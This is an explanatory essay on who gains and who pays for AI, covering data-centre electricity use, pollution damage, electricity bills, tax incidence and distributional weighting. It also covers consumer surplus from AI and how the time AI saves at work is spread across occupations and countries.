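# Who benefits from AI and who bears its costs, by income group and region

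## What does it mean to ask who benefits from AI and who pays?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that writes, translates, programs, recognises images and does other work that until recently only people could do. It runs on large numbers of specialised chips, which need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. AI benefits the people who use it, some of the workers whose jobs it makes easier, the owners of the companies that sell it and the governments that tax them. Users and companies bear many of the costs, since they pay for the service and the equipment. But AI also harms some people who had no part in the decision to build or use it, such as a family downwind of a power plant or a translator whose clients have switched to a chatbot.

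Economists separate the size of the total gain from how it is distributed. A country can gain a lot overall from a new technology while many of its people end up worse off. Most measurements of AI's gains and costs so far come from the United States, whose electricity markets, health insurance and employment law differ from those of other rich countries, and even more from those of poor ones. American figures are therefore at best a rough guide to what happens in Ireland or Kenya.

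### One request and the people behind it

Suppose an accountant in Chicago asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. She or her employer pays a monthly subscription, or she uses a free version and the AI company covers the cost from advertising or investors' money. Her request goes to a data centre, a building full of computers that may be several states away. Chips there run a model, the very large program that produces the answer. The company made the model earlier by feeding it enormous amounts of text and images, a process called training.

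Money flows back along the same path. The AI company pays for the data centre, which it may own or rent from a cloud-computing firm. The data centre's operator pays an electricity utility, which pays the owners of power plants, who buy fuel. Some operators burn gas on site instead, because a grid connection takes too long. The operator also buys chips from designers such as Nvidia, which hire specialised factories, mostly in East Asia, to make them. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a review by the International Energy Agency, reports that capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026. Some of that spending becomes income for builders and electricians, and a lot of it goes to chipmakers. The agency also expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at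 least the end of 2027, which puts the few firms that make it in a good position to charge more.

The question also covers the people whose work went into the model. Data workers label pictures, grade a model's answers and remove violent material. Writers and artists produced much of the text and many of the images, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that they often neither agreed to this use nor received anything for it. Researchers have studied the data workers very little. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI's effects on human well-being. About 1% of them, perhaps eight studies, looked at the social effects of producing AI's computing, such as mining, the siting of infrastructure and insecure data work in poorer countries. Evidence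 on who bears AI's costs is therefore most limited for some of the poorest people involved.

AI also affects people who never signed or bought anything. Neighbours of the power plant breathe its exhaust, and other electricity customers share a grid with the data centre. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a case in West London, where some housing developers learned from 2022 on that they might have to wait until 2037 for an electricity connection. The grid company allocated capacity on a first-come, first-served basis, and data centres had taken a lot of it. But data centres were only one cause of the shortage, and they do other work besides AI.

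### How much electricity AI uses

A single text request uses very little electricity. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) collects the public estimates, which cluster around 0.3 watt-hours, about what a microwave oven uses in a second. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs three thousandths of a cent. But when a model reasons at length and carries out several steps by itself, the chips alone may use around 50 watt-hours.

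Chatbot questions account for only a small share of AI's electricity use. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* repeats an International Energy Agency calculation that 10 billion text requests a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use 3.65 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year. That is about 2% of the 155 TWh used in 2025 by data centres that specialise in AI. The rest presumably goes to training, video, automated office work and the AI inside search engines, advertising and social media, but companies publish no breakdown. Nobody outside them can say whose use accounts for most of the electricity, which makes it hard to match the costs of AI's power supply to the people who benefit from it.

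The usual reference for data centre electricity use in the United States is the federally funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) uses shipment data to estimate how many servers are running, multiplies by the power each type draws, and adds storage, networking and cooling, but excludes cryptocurrency mining. The June 2026 update estimates that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The model projects that consumption will grow by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, to about 300 TWh. The central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of national electricity, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

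AI now uses roughly 1 or 2% of American electricity and less than half of what data centres use, though estimates differ. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the electricity industry's research institute, puts AI's share of data centre electricity at 15–25%. Our World in Data estimates that AI-focused data centres use roughly 2% of all American electricity and all data centres 5%, which makes the AI-focused share about 40%. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, since EPRI's figure covers AI work and Our World in Data's covers whole buildings that mainly do such work. The rest of data centre electricity goes to email, films, banking, maps and other services. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of data centre electricity by 2030, before counting their cooling.

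Readers who attribute all the harm in a study of "data centres" to AI overstate AI's share. The error is smaller for studies of recent growth. The IEA found that data centres' electricity use rose by 17% worldwide in 2025, while use by AI-focused centres rose by 50%. On those figures, AI-focused centres accounted for nearly three-quarters of the increase.

### Smoke, bills and who ends up paying

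An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that causes it. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an example in 1920. Similarly, when a gas plant runs more hours because of a data centre, its exhaust raises the risk of illness and early death for people downwind. Neither the accountant in Chicago, the AI company nor the plant compensates them. The people downwind could in principle bargain with the plant's owner, but *Externalities*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund, gives the usual reasons why such bargains fail: they are expensive to arrange, the facts are uncertain, and one side knows more than the other. Externalities can also be good. If AI helps someone fix a flaw in free software, everyone who runs that software benefits.

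A price effect, which textbooks call a pecuniary externality, is a loss or gain that reaches other people only through changed prices or wages. When data centres' demand for electricity raises its price, households that have nothing to do with AI pay more. Their loss is largely a gain for electricity sellers.

An example with invented numbers shows why economists separate transfers between groups from losses to society as a whole. Suppose a grid's existing customers use 100 million megawatt-hours a year, and new data centres raise the price from $50 to $55 per megawatt-hour. If those customers use as much as before, they pay $500 million a year more and power plant owners collect the same $500 million, so the loss and the gain cancel out. Now suppose the data centres also need 10 million extra megawatt-hours from gas plants, and each extra megawatt-hour does $10 of damage to health and climate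 that the plants' owners do not pay for. This damage of $100 million a year is smaller than the transfer, but nobody collects it, so it is a loss to society as a whole.

Looking only at total gains and losses captures pollution but misses higher electricity bills, which may be what hurts a poor household most. A study for Virginia's legislature, which Marciniak cites, estimated that growing demand, chiefly from data centres, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity costs. An increase of $25 a month, or $300 a year, would be 1.5% of income for a household on $20,000 and 0.2% for one on $150,000. Richer households do tend to use more power, but not seven times as much. A charge that takes a larger share of income from poorer households than from richer ones is regressive, even if all the money becomes profit for someone else. Prices don't have to rise, however. Where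 a grid has spare capacity, a large and steady new customer can bring prices down by spreading the grid's fixed costs more widely.

The two kinds of effect are hard to separate in practice. Faivre and Cen count higher electricity prices near data centres as an externality, which is reasonable when a utility builds a power line for a data centre and spreads the cost over all its customers. Building the line uses steel and labour, and households help pay for it even though someone else uses it. If prices rise only because power is scarcer, generators gain what households lose. The Virginia estimate includes both effects, since it covers new plants and lines as well as more expensive power. Calling the whole increase an externality makes AI look more wasteful than it is, but calling it all a price effect hides the subsidy that data centres receive from other customers.

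The same applies to wages. When a client gets a translation from a chatbot, the translator loses roughly what the client saves. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing workers is not in itself an externality, but add that other people bear some of the consequences, because the government loses payroll tax just as more people need its support.

The remaining term is incidence: who ends up bearing a cost or receiving a gain, as opposed to who first hands over or collects the money. Suppose a state taxes the electricity that data centres use, as Virginia has decided to do in what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax of its kind. The data centre's operator sends the cheque. It may then charge AI companies more, and they may charge the accountant more, or it may absorb the tax and leave less for its shareholders. In a competitive market the split depends on elasticity, the percentage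 by which the amount that people buy or sell changes when the price changes by 1%:

buyers' share of the tax = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The side of a market that can more easily change how much it buys or sells bears less of a tax, whomever the law names as the taxpayer. For example, with a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1 (ignoring its minus sign), buyers bear three-quarters of the tax. This calculation is only a starting point for AI, because a few firms dominate several stages of the supply chain and can set prices. Gains can also pass from one party to another. A tax break for a data centre, for instance, may end up benefiting whoever sold it the land.

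### When price effects do reduce the total

The claim that price effects cancel out assumes that people can trade and insure everything that matters to them. Economists have long known that this assumption is shaky. *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) argues that price effects matter when people can't trade some contingent claims, which are contracts, such as insurance, that pay out if a particular event happens.

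If everyone could insure against every risk on fair terms, households would already hold policies that paid out when electricity prices jumped, and translators would hold policies that paid out when AI halved the going rate for their work. Price changes would still transfer money between people, but they would have shared the risk beforehand as well as they could. No such policies are on sale, so when electricity prices rise, a household loses money in the year it can least spare it, and the money goes to an electricity generator that is already having a good year. Both might have agreed in advance to limit the swing, with the household paying a little in ordinary years in return. Because they had no way to make that deal, a tax or subsidy with a similar effect could leave both better off.

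Greenwald and Stiglitz generalised the point in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), showing that when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, there is almost always some tax that would help at least one person and harm nobody. Their result does not show how large the benefit would be, or that any particular tax on AI or cap on electricity prices would achieve it. For most purposes it is still reasonable to treat a price effect as mainly a transfer, provided one remembers that the people who lose usually had no way to insure against it.

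### Dividing people by income and by place

Researchers group winners and losers mainly by income and by place. Grouping by income shows whether a cost takes a larger share of what poor people have than of what rich people have. Some economists also apply distributional weights, multipliers that make a dollar gained or lost count for more when the person is poorer. Grouping by place compares neighbourhoods, counties, states or countries.

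Location affects who pays for AI because data centres cluster. They use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but they used 22% of Ireland's in 2024 and use more than a quarter of Virginia's. EPRI estimates that Virginia's share could reach 41–59% by 2030. A single large data centre can draw as much power as 80,000 to 800,000 homes. A cost that would be trivial if spread across the whole country can be heavy for the customers of one utility, while the people whose requests the servers handle live all over the world.

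Sorting by place and sorting by income can give opposite answers about the same project. Suppose a data centre is built in a county where the typical household earns $150,000 and a tenth of households live on less than $30,000. Sorting by place shows a burden on a rich community, which may also collect a lot of tax from the project. Sorting by income may show that the burden falls most heavily on the poorest tenth, who feel a higher electricity bill more and may own no property whose tax rate could fall. A study that has only county averages cannot settle which description is right and can easily miss the burden on the poorest households.

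Pollution also makes it harder to divide benefits and harms by region, because it crosses county lines. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) traces an air pollution hotspot spanning more than one state to the turbines at a single site. People across the state line breathe that air but cannot vote in the county that approved the project and have no claim on the taxes it pays there.

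## How can gains and harms to different groups be put in one account?

Economists usually weigh gains against harms through benefit–cost analysis. They put a dollar value on every effect of a decision and subtract the costs from the benefits. The result is a single number that doesn't show how the decision affects particular groups, such as families living downwind of a power plant. To show those effects, an analyst needs a table with a row for each group and a column for each kind of effect.

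Drawing up the table takes six steps. The analyst chooses a comparison case, lists the effects, assigns each effect to groups, converts it to money, adds up each group's row and, if a single number is wanted, adds the rows together. The arithmetic is easy, but most of the steps require judgement, so two careful analysts can start from the same data and one can find a net gain where the other finds a net loss.

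### Compared with what?

A gain or loss is the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise. For AI, "otherwise" could mean a world with no AI, a world with somewhat less of it, or a world where the same AI runs somewhere else.

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates the external damages from generating data centres' electricity, meaning the money value of harm to health and climate that the polluter does not pay for. The estimate is $66 per megawatt-hour for a data centre in Oregon and $152 for one in Iowa, where the grid is dirtier. A data centre in Oregon that uses a million megawatt-hours a year would therefore do $66 million more damage a year than no data centre, $33 million more than a data centre half its size, and $86 million less than the same data centre in Iowa.

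All three answers are correct, but they suit different decisions. If the company will go to Iowa when an Oregon county turns it down, the national effect of the county's decision is the $86 million, though the county's residents may care more about the air they breathe. A legislature considering a tax on AI's electricity needs the comparison with less AI. The comparison with no AI answers the broadest question, whether the technology has been worth having, but it is the hardest to make because nobody can observe 2026 without AI.

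In *Circular No. A-94* (2023), the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees federal spending and regulation, tells agencies, as a general rule, to count only what a decision adds. It tells them to be especially careful with subsidies for things that would have happened anyway. If a data centre would have come to a state without a tax break, the state loses revenue by granting one and cannot count the centre's jobs as a gain from it.

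### Filling in the table

Besides higher prices and lost work, Faivre and Cen include misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, weaker computer security and the risk of catastrophe among AI's possible harms to others. An account needs to list gains as well as harms, from cheaper services to higher profits. It also needs to list price effects, which add up to about zero across groups but show who paid whom. The main danger in listing effects is counting something twice. If a data centre's taxes allow a county to cut property tax, and house prices rise as a result, the lower tax and the higher house prices are largely the same gain.

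Assigning effects to groups means tracing money to the people who receive it. OMB treats companies as intermediaries, so "the technology industry" should not have its own row in the account. Its profits belong to the households that own its shares. Governments also take part of the money in taxes. If a project raises a group's wages by $100 and the group pays 20% tax on the increase, the group gains $80 and the public budget gains $20.

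Prices are the usual starting point for putting a money value on things that people buy and sell. The risk of death has no market price, so economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Muller uses $10 million, a figure that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based on surveys and on the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs.

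In January 2026, the EPA itself stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and PM2.5, the most common kinds of air pollution (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). PM2.5 consists of particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, which raise death rates. The agency announced the change alongside a rule for combustion turbines, which some data centres run on site. Its reason was that earlier estimates had given "a false sense of precision". *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, calls the agency's arguments unsupported. The estimates are rough. Muller puts the damage from all American data centres in 2025, climate included, at about $25 billion, but other reasonable assumptions give anything from $10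 billion to $33 billion. Still, leaving the damage out of the total counts it as zero, which is a worse estimate than any figure in that range.

The following table is for an invented region where people have started using AI and a data centre has opened. Each household stands for a group of equal size, and the figures are dollars a year.

| Household's income | AI services | Wages | Shares | Electricity bill | Harm to health | Total |
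|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | +40 | −60 | 0 | −60 | −20 | −100 |
| $80,000 | +100 | −20 | +20 | −80 | −20 | 0 |
| $200,000 | +200 | +60 | +160 | −100 | −20 | +300 |
| All three | +340 | −20 | +180 | −240 | −60 | +200 |

The region gains $200 for every three households, but the poorest household is $100 worse off. The increase in electricity bills is regressive. The richest household pays the most, but its extra $100 is only 0.05% of its income, while the poorest household's extra $60 is 0.24%. The table also leaves out power plant owners who live elsewhere and receive some of the $240 in higher bills as profit. Including them would raise the total without helping anybody in the region.

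The table also has no column for privacy, because nobody has a good price for it. For effects like that, OMB suggests a break-even calculation of how large the missing cost would have to be to change the conclusion. Here the break-even cost is $200, so the region as a whole has lost if the three households together would pay more than that to keep the data that AI companies collect about them private.

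### Average and marginal electricity

Nobody can trace a data centre's electricity to a particular power plant, so analysts need a rule for assigning emissions to the data centre. Average attribution assigns every customer on the grid the same emissions per megawatt-hour. Marginal attribution instead counts the added emissions from plants that ran more because the data centre joined the grid.

Muller estimates how much electricity each of some 2,800 data centres used in 2025 and multiplies it by the average emissions per megawatt-hour of the surrounding grid region. That average includes nuclear plants and wind farms, which emit nothing. He explains that this method treats data centres as average load, which mostly draws on plants that run around the clock.

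The difference between average and marginal damage depends on the grid. If a grid gets 60% of its electricity from nuclear and wind and 40% from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, its average emissions are 0.16 tonnes per megawatt-hour. But the nuclear plants and wind farms already produce all they can, so the gas plants meet any extra demand, and marginal emissions are 0.4 tonnes. At $190 a tonne, Muller's main value for climate damage, a megawatt-hour does $30 of damage by the average method and $76 by the marginal one. The average can also be higher than the marginal figure. If coal plants emitting 1 tonne per megawatt-hour supply 70% of the electricity and the same gas plants supply 30%, the average damage is $156 per megawatt-hour, but the marginal damage is still $76 if the gas plants meet the extra demand.

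Marginal attribution is the better method for deciding whether to build something, since it measures what the decision changes. It doesn't work for dividing up existing pollution. If an analyst assigned 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide to every customer on the nuclear and wind grid, the total would be two and a half times what the plants emit. Marginal estimates also become less reliable over longer periods. In its first year a data centre makes existing plants run harder, but over ten years it may lead someone to build a solar farm or keep an old coal plant open, so the estimate becomes a forecast of what utilities will build. Muller's numbers are therefore a reasonable measure of data centres' share of the damage from American electricity, but a less reliable guide to how much the next data centre will add.

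### Counties, neighbourhoods and state lines

Muller's air pollution model works county by county, which is adequate for estimating a national total but less so for identifying who is harmed. For example, a gas plant in a county of 100,000 people might raise PM2.5 by 1 microgram per cubic metre for the 5,000 who live closest and by 0.05 for everyone else, an average of about 0.1. If the risk of death rises in proportion to exposure, and the people near the plant are no frailer than the rest, the average gives the right number of deaths. But it attributes only 5% of the harm to the 5,000 neighbours, who actually bear about half. If they are also poorer than the rest of the county, a table built from county data will assign much of the harm to the wrong income group.

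The analyst also has to decide whether to record harm where it is caused or where people suffer it. Muller maps it both ways. Data centres in Texas and Virginia cause 30% of the damage. When the damage is mapped to where people breathe the pollution, the worst-affected counties are in big cities, because so many people live there. Houston, Dallas and San Antonio each bear more than $10 million a year, and Chicago, Pittsburgh and Detroit also have high totals. Even in Boston and Los Angeles, very small increases in pollution add up to a significant sum.

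Mixing the two methods produces some misleading ratios. Muller attributes $665 million of damage to data centres in North Dakota, while the data-processing industry added only $121 million to the state's output in 2024. That is more than five dollars of harm for every dollar of output, but the two figures cover different groups of people, as Muller himself points out. The $121 million covers one state, while the $665 million includes harm to people everywhere. About 80% of the national damage total comes from greenhouse gases, which do harm worldwide, much of it in future decades. North Dakotans probably bear only a small part of the $665 million, and we can't tell from his figures whether they gain more than they lose.

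### One year's income or a lifetime's

OMB's method sorts people by annual income, which is what most surveys record. Some people with low incomes this year, such as medical students or pensioners who live partly on savings, are not poor over the long term. Lifetime income would put them in a higher group, but researchers have to estimate it because it includes future wages.

If a household earns $20,000 this year but will average $50,000 a year over its lifetime, an extra $300 a year on its electricity bill takes 1.5% of its current income but only 0.6% of its lifetime average. Sorting households by lifetime income will therefore tend to make higher bills look less regressive. Which measure is better depends on whether the household can borrow against its future income or draw on savings. A medical student can probably borrow, but a warehouse worker between jobs often can't, so this year's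 income is a better guide to how much a higher bill hurts her.

### Counting a poorer household's dollar for more

The rows of the table add up to +$200 only if a dollar matters equally to everyone who gains or loses it. Distributional weights drop that assumption. The usual formula is

w = (y / y_ref)^(−e)

where y is the household's income, y_ref is a reference income at which the weight is 1 (usually the national median), and e is the speed at which an extra dollar loses value as income rises. The formula comes from a simple model of well-being in which income y produces well-being of y^(1−e) / (1−e), or the logarithm of y when e is 1. One more dollar then adds y^(−e), and dividing by the same expression for the reference income gives the weight. If e is 0, every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary benefit–cost analysis. If e is 1, a household with half the income gets twice the weight.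 At 1.4, OMB's default, it gets about 2.6 times the weight.

In the invented region, the household on $25,000 loses $100, the one on $200,000 gains $300 and the one in between breaks even. With a reference income of $80,000 and e at 1.4, the poorest household's weight is about 5.1 and the richest household's about 0.28. The weighted loss is about $510 and the weighted gain about $83, so the sum is about −$426. A weighted dollar has the same value as a dollar to a household on $80,000, so the region's loss of well-being is the same as if one such household had lost $426.

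| e | Weight at $25,000 | Weight at $200,000 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +$200 |
| 0.53 | 1.85 | 0.62 | about $0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.4 | −$200 |
| 1.4 | 5.1 | 0.28 | −$426 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.16 | −$976 |

The weighted sum changes sign when e is about 0.53. The richer household has eight times the poorer one's income and gains three times what the poorer one loses, so the weighted gain and loss are equal when 8^e = 3. The reference income does not appear in that equation, so it affects the size of the weighted sum but not its sign.

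Economists estimate e from choices such as how much insurance people buy and how they spread their spending over time. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) cites a recent review of such estimates that suggests a range of 1.2 to 2.0. The invented region comes out behind at every value in that range. But if the richest household gained $3,000 instead of $300, the region would come out ahead at 1.4 and behind at 2.0, so we could not tell from the evidence on e whether the region was better or worse off overall.

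Very low incomes produce huge weights. At an e of 1.4, a data worker in a poor country who earns $2,000 a year would get a weight of 175. Acland worries that effects on a few very poor people could then determine the result of every analysis, which might discredit the method, so he limits his weights to between 0.2 and 5. He admits that these limits are arbitrary. They also make the result much less sensitive to e, so raising e from 1.4 to 2.0 moves the sum in the example only from −$417 to −$440.

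Most of the practical problems come from the data. Published figures usually group households into income bands, and a weight based on the middle of a band is too low, because weights rise faster towards the bottom than they fall towards the top. For a band from $20,000 to $50,000, the weight at the midpoint is 3.2, but the average weight is nearly 3.6 if incomes are evenly spread. Surveys also tend to report income before taxes and benefits, which gives poor households too much weight because it makes them look poorer than they are and rich households richer. Household size matters too, since an income of $60,000 goes further for two people than for five. Acland finds that Hispanic Americans live in households with 0.85 more members on average than other Americans, so an analysis that ignores household size gives them too little weight.

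The formula also assumes small gains and losses, which is reasonable for an electricity bill, but some of AI's effects are much larger. If a translator's household income falls from $50,000 to $25,000, the household's weight rises from 1.9 to 5.1. Multiplying the $25,000 loss by the starting weight gives about $48,000, while adding up the loss dollar by dollar as the weight rises gives about $77,000. An analyst who uses only each household's starting weight can therefore understate the harm from losing a job by more than a third.

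### The value of a life at different incomes

Harm to health needs separate treatment because the standard value of a statistical life already favours poorer people. Richer people will generally pay more to reduce the same risk, so an analysis based strictly on willingness to pay would put a higher value on their lives. Federal agencies don't do this, and Muller applies his $10 million to people of every age and income. The harm to health in the invented table is therefore the same $20 for all three households, which corresponds to a 1-in-500,000 risk of death.

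Suppose that what people would pay to avoid a given risk rises with income as y^h. The value of a life tailored to income is then V × (y / y_ref)^h, where V is the value at the reference income. Multiplying by the distributional weight gives

V × (y / y_ref)^(h − e)

If h equals e, income drops out and every life counts as V. An equal value for all lives then already reflects willingness to pay adjusted by the weights, so applying the weights again counts equity twice. With the weights from the example, $10 million would become $51 million for someone in the household on $25,000 and $2.8 million for someone in the household on $200,000.

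It is unclear whether h equals e. Many estimates from American wages put h between 0.5 and 0.7, though some are 1 or higher. If h is 0.6 and e is 1.4, consistent weighting would give about $25 million for the poorer person and $4.8 million for the richer one, so the equal $10 million includes only part of the adjustment. OMB tells agencies to be cautious about weighting such values, since they may already reflect income "partly or fully". The simplest solution is to weight every column except health, which changes the invented region's sum from −$426 to −$359.

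Using the same value of life for everyone can leave poor people worse off when they pay for the protection. A household with an income of $25,000 might be willing to pay $50 to remove a risk that the standard method values at $100. A rule that removes the risk but adds $80 to the household's electricity bill would pass a cost-benefit test, even though the household would rather keep the $80. This objection doesn't apply if the data centre or its customers pay.

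### Weights in official analysis

The United States briefly made weights part of official practice. In April 2023, OMB published a draft revision of Circular A-4, its main guide to analysing regulations, which dated from 2003. The draft included weights, and the final version that November kept them, as Xie describes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Circular A-94, the companion guide for spending programmes, came out at the same time with the same formula. It allows agencies to present a weighted sum as their main estimate, as a supplement or not at all.

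Few agencies had time to try it. In 2024 Acland worked on an analysis at the Food and Drug Administration that he writes was the first with distributional weights to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order that required OMB's director to revoke the new Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version.

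Supporters of weights say they correct a mistake. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, told OMB that ignoring how an extra dollar loses value as income rises was "a clear empirical flaw" in ordinary benefit–cost analysis. Acland adds that measuring effects in dollars makes the same benefit count for less when it goes to a poorer person, who can't pay as much for it. In this view, an unweighted sum already gives every dollar a weight of 1.

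Opponents reply that weights disguise a moral choice as a measurement. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center (2023) argued that with weights "the value judgment is buried in the numbers" and that the public would find it harder to see how officials reached a decision. Past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, the field's professional association, also opposed the draft weights in a joint letter.

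The amount of insurance a woman buys is evidence of how much less an extra dollar would mean to her if she were richer, but not of whether a dollar means less to her than to a poorer neighbour, who may want different things. To use it to weight gains and harms to different people, an analyst has to assume that everyone's well-being depends on income in much the same way, and then decide that the government should maximise total well-being. Neither the assumption nor the decision comes from the data. But giving a dollar the same weight for everyone is also a moral decision, and I don't see how an analyst who produces a single number can avoid making one.

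A more practical objection is that weighting can favor very wasteful ways of helping people. At an e of 1.4, a rule passes the weighted test even if it costs the household on $200,000 $1,000 and brings the household on $25,000 only $60. By OMB's rule of thumb, a dollar of tax revenue costs the economy about $1.25, so the government could deliver the same $60 through the tax system at a cost of about $75. The objection is strong if the government would really make that payment. Otherwise the choice is between the wasteful rule and nothing, and the weighted sum shows how much the poorer household loses if nothing is done.

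In *Advice on Guidance*, a review of the draft circular, Blomquist takes a middle position that would suit studies of AI. He wants analysts to show net benefits for each group and to base the main estimate on ordinary market values. Readers who think e should be 0.5 or 2 can then apply their own weights to each group's net benefits. Someone must still estimate those net benefits, and *Guidance Is Not Enough*, an article on the same revision, criticizes most commenters for arguing about the wording and paying little attention to the work needed to carry it out. For AI, much of that work means finding out who uses the services, who owns the shares and who breathes the air pollution.

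## Who gains from using AI and from owning it?

AI benefits people in three main ways. Users get services worth more to them than they pay, workers and employers get more done in the same time, and shareholders own companies whose value has risen. Researchers measure each benefit differently, and adding the results together would count some gains twice. If a chatbot saves a freelance editor an hour a day, she will value it partly for that reason, so the same hour counts as both value to a user and output at work. A company's share price largely reflects the money investors expect it to collect later from users and employers.

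### What people would want for giving AI up

Most people pay nothing for AI, so sales are a poor guide to what it is worth to them. Economists instead estimate consumer surplus, the value of a service to its users beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The answers gave the researchers a curve showing what share of users would keep their access at each price. The area under that curve, up to $500, is the average value, which came to $124.50 a month. The national total is then

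annual surplus = average monthly value × number of users × 12

Generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to its 115 million users aged 18 to 64, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's update in *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, because the number of users grew even though the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

The median user wanted about $11 a month. About 12% of people turned down even $500. The calculation counts each of them at $500, so they account for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them may depend on AI for their living, which would make the true total higher. Others may not have taken a hypothetical offer seriously. The total is therefore much less certain than the finding that a typical user gets a modest benefit.

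Richer users value AI somewhat more, apparently because they use it more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people with higher incomes were less likely to accept the money, after accounting for personal characteristics such as age, education and ethnicity. The link with income halved and was no longer statistically significant when they also accounted for how people used AI, including how often and whether for work. The median value regular users placed on AI was $37 a month higher than the median for infrequent users.

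This surplus is spread fairly widely among users. Its median value is about $137 a year, which is 0.5% of a $25,000 income and 0.07% of a $200,000 income. Like any dollar measure of benefit, this figure may understate what poorer users gain. But people who don't use AI get none of the surplus, and in late 2025 they were still 44% of American adults under 65.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers receive most of the gains, because the surplus is far larger than the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide were expected to spend on these tools in 2025. Two of them had earlier compared $97 billion of surplus in 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue, figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The more recent comparison leaves out sales to businesses and covers a period when investors were paying for much of the free service. If a few companies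 end up with little competition, they could raise prices and turn some of the users' surplus into profit.

### Time saved at work

Researchers measure AI's effect on output by running experiments in which only some workers have AI, by surveying companies, or by looking at which tasks people give to AI. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, uses the last method and covers far more countries than any experiment could.

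Fan and Nguyen's data come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Between January 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic released five samples of about a million conversations each. Software matched each conversation to a task from an American catalogue of occupations, such as modifying a program or answering a customer's question. The last three samples also record the user's country. Their main results cover 86 countries with good data on wages and employment. China is missing because Anthropic doesn't operate there. The data also exclude business traffic that reaches Claude through other companies' software.

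For each task in each country, they calculate

value of time saved = conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage

Changing existing software, for example, takes an estimated 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it, a saving of 3.24 hours. This task made up 4.3% of conversations in February 2026. If people had 800 million AI conversations a week, 34 million would involve this task and would save 111 million hours. At the American wage for computer work, $50.89 an hour, that time would be worth $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

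Adding up all tasks at each country's own wages gives $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the 86 countries' combined GDP. The figure was $1.2 trillion in August 2025, and most of the increase came from more conversations. But the estimate of 800 million conversations rests on several assumptions. Fan and Nguyen start from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly Claude users, then assume that half are active on any day, that each has three conversations, and that Claude handles a quarter of all professional AI conversations. Other plausible values give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

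The distribution doesn't depend on that total. In the United States, professionals are 23% of workers, but professional work accounts for 84% of the time saved.

| Occupation group | Average pay | Share of workers | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary jobs, such as cleaning | $41,000 | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| Service and sales | $43,000 | 14.6% | 4.1% |
| Skilled farm work | $44,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
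| Clerical | $50,000 | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Machine operation | $54,000 | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Crafts and trades | $61,000 | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Technicians | $75,000 | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| Professionals | $98,000 | 23.2% | 83.6% |
| Managers | $119,000 | 11.7% | 5.7% |

The figure for technicians is zero only because the American catalogue lists their tasks under professional occupations. Even so, AI saves about 13 times as many hours per worker in professional work as in service and sales work, and each hour saved is worth more than twice as much.

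Fan and Nguyen summarise each country's pattern in a concentration index. The standard formula for such an index is

index = 2 × Σ g × (R − ½)

where g is an occupation group's share of the time saved and R is its place in the country's pay ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. An index of 0 means that the time saved is in proportion to employment, and an index near 1 means that nearly all of it is in the best-paid work. They report 0.49 for the United States, 0.84 for India and 0.98 for Tanzania. Their own formula multiplies by each group's share of employment a second time, which the standard one does not. The figures in the table give 0.44 by the standard formula, so the correction is small for the United States, and it vanishes where one group has all the gains.

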